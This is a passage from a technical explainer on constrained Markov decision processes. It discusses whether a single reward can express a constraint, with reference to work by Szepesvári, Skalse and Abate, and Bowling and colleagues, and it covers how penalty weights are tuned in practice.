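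Szepesvári also uses a changing reward, but aims for a single final policy. The policy takes small gradient steps, and the multipliers adapt faster so that they respond to the current policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the agent had to choose a costly action at least half the time. With step sizes of 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the multiplier, the policy slowly converged to choosing that action half the time. When the step sizes were swapped, it kept swinging between the two deterministic policies. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers on two-timescale learning in CMDPs use the swapped arrangement, in which the policy adapts faster. The simulation had no noise, and he knew of no complete proof that adapting the multipliers faster works in general.

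### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), use a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the suboptimal ones. They argue that because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, the reward should also favor the better of two imperfect ones.

In their main theorem, Skalse and Abate show that if any single reward ranks policies correctly for a task with several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. The idea of the proof is simple when the ranking depends only on the returns V₀, …, Vₘ. Two policies with the same returns must then also have the same return under the single reward. Since all these returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the return under the single reward must be a weighted sum of V₀, …, Vₘ plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare this result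 to Harsanyi's theorem in social choice theory, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on a group's preferences.

They turn a constraint into a ranking by placing every feasible policy above every infeasible one, then ranking the feasible policies by V₀ and the infeasible ones by V₁. In the two-state example, policies improve as p rises to 2/3 and get worse after that. A reward whose return is linear in p can't produce this ranking. They conclude that a constrained task has an equivalent reward only in degenerate cases, when both rewards already rank all policies the same way, every policy is feasible, or none is.

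They also treat the problem as infeasible when the highest possible V₁ exactly equals the threshold, but the policies that reach the threshold are feasible. The ranking then ignores V₀ for policies whose V₁ is below the threshold and uses it for policies that reach the threshold, which a weighted sum generally can't do. A ban on certain states is an example, because no policy can exceed its threshold.

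### Which axioms a constraint violates

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

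- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though they may be equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
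- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee a utility for each complete history. The reward for a step could then be the increase in utility, but computing it might require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. If step t comes before history h, the utility is

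u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

so the reward depends only on the latest observation and action. The discount may vary from step to step.

A constraint on an expected return can violate independence. In the two-state example, "always left" is better than "always right" because "always right" is infeasible. This preference reverses when we mix each policy with "always left", giving "always left" probability 2/3. The first mixture is still "always left", with V₀ = 0.25. The second has V₀ = 0.5 and V₁ = 0, so it is feasible and better than the first.

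Continuity fails too. The optimal policy p = 2/3 is better than "always left", which is better than "always right", but no mixture of p = 2/3 and "always right" is exactly as good as "always left". A mixture that uses "always right" with any positive probability is infeasible and hence worse than "always left". If that probability is zero, the mixture is just p = 2/3, which is better.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate both failures with the four possible sequences of two actions, L and R. In their continuity example, they mistakenly treat RR as infeasible. Their table shows that RR is feasible, and continuity holds for the three distributions as printed. Replacing RR with LR as the third distribution gives a valid counterexample.

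These violations can be taken as an objection to the hypothesis or to the constraint. Independence is plausible because, once a coin has landed, the outcome that did not occur no longer seems to matter. A constraint on an expected return makes it matter, since the possibility of starting in R can offset a move to the right from L. Such offsetting suits an energy budget better than a rule against injuring people. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis. Szepesvári treats constraints as part of the problem's definition and therefore finds the hypothesis limiting.

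### When one reward is enough

A ban on certain states conflicts less with the axioms. Suppose the designer ranks policies by how little they visit the forbidden states and breaks ties by V₀. Both quantities are linear in the occupancy measure, so independence holds and only continuity fails. No single reward reproduces the whole ranking, but in a finite CMDP, subtracting a large enough penalty for visiting the forbidden states gives a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the ranking.

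To see this, suppose that no policy has V₁ above the threshold c₁ and that some policy reaches it. Let λ* be an optimal multiplier, choose a weight w > λ*, and let π maximize V₀ + w(V₁ − c₁). Since an optimal policy of the CMDP scores P* on this objective,

V₀(π) + w(V₁(π) − c₁) ≥ P*, while strong duality gives V₀(π) + λ*(V₁(π) − c₁) ≤ P*.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (w − λ*)(V₁(π) − c₁) ≥ 0. So π is feasible, and by the first inequality it is also optimal. But the weight may have to be very large, because otherwise a small gain in reward can outweigh a tiny chance of a violation, as with the finite penalty in Sauté RL.

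When a constraint requires randomizing, a designer needs an objective that the general argument doesn't cover. Adding an entropy bonus provides one, because the bonus depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the state and action. It can also make the maximizer unique.

Enlarging the state, for example with the accumulated violation or the remaining credit, allows the best policy to be deterministic in the new state and still vary its behavior in the old one. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same step for an agent that dislikes variance. This agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first reward.

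### Tuning a penalty weight by hand

A designer who tries one penalty weight after another is searching for λ*. In the two-state example, this search never finds the best policy, because the solver's policy jumps from one end of the Pareto front to the other when the weight crosses 1.

The loss in reward depends on the size of the jump. Suppose the designer uses the feasible policy that is optimal for weights just above λ*. With one constraint, this policy also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, so its loss is λ* times its slack. In the two-state example, the loss is 1 · 0.25 = 0.25, half of the optimal reward. If a large problem has many policies with slightly different trade-offs, the slack may be small and a hand-tuned weight may be good enough. The loss can be large when the agent has only a few very different options, as in the monitoring problem.

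The designer can check for this problem by plotting V₁ against the weight. If V₁ jumps across the threshold even when the weight changes in very small steps, ties are a likely cause, although unreliable training can produce a similar jump. With one constraint, the designer can keep a policy from each side of the jump and mix the two.

A tuned weight may also stop being appropriate when conditions change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. The right weights also depend on the start distribution. Suppose the designer of the two-state example chooses a weight of 1.05 when the agent starts in L 75% of the time, and this share later falls to 40%. The constraint no longer binds, so the agent could always go right and earn 1, but with the old weight it still always goes left and earns 0.6.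 The threshold of 0 would have been correct in both situations.
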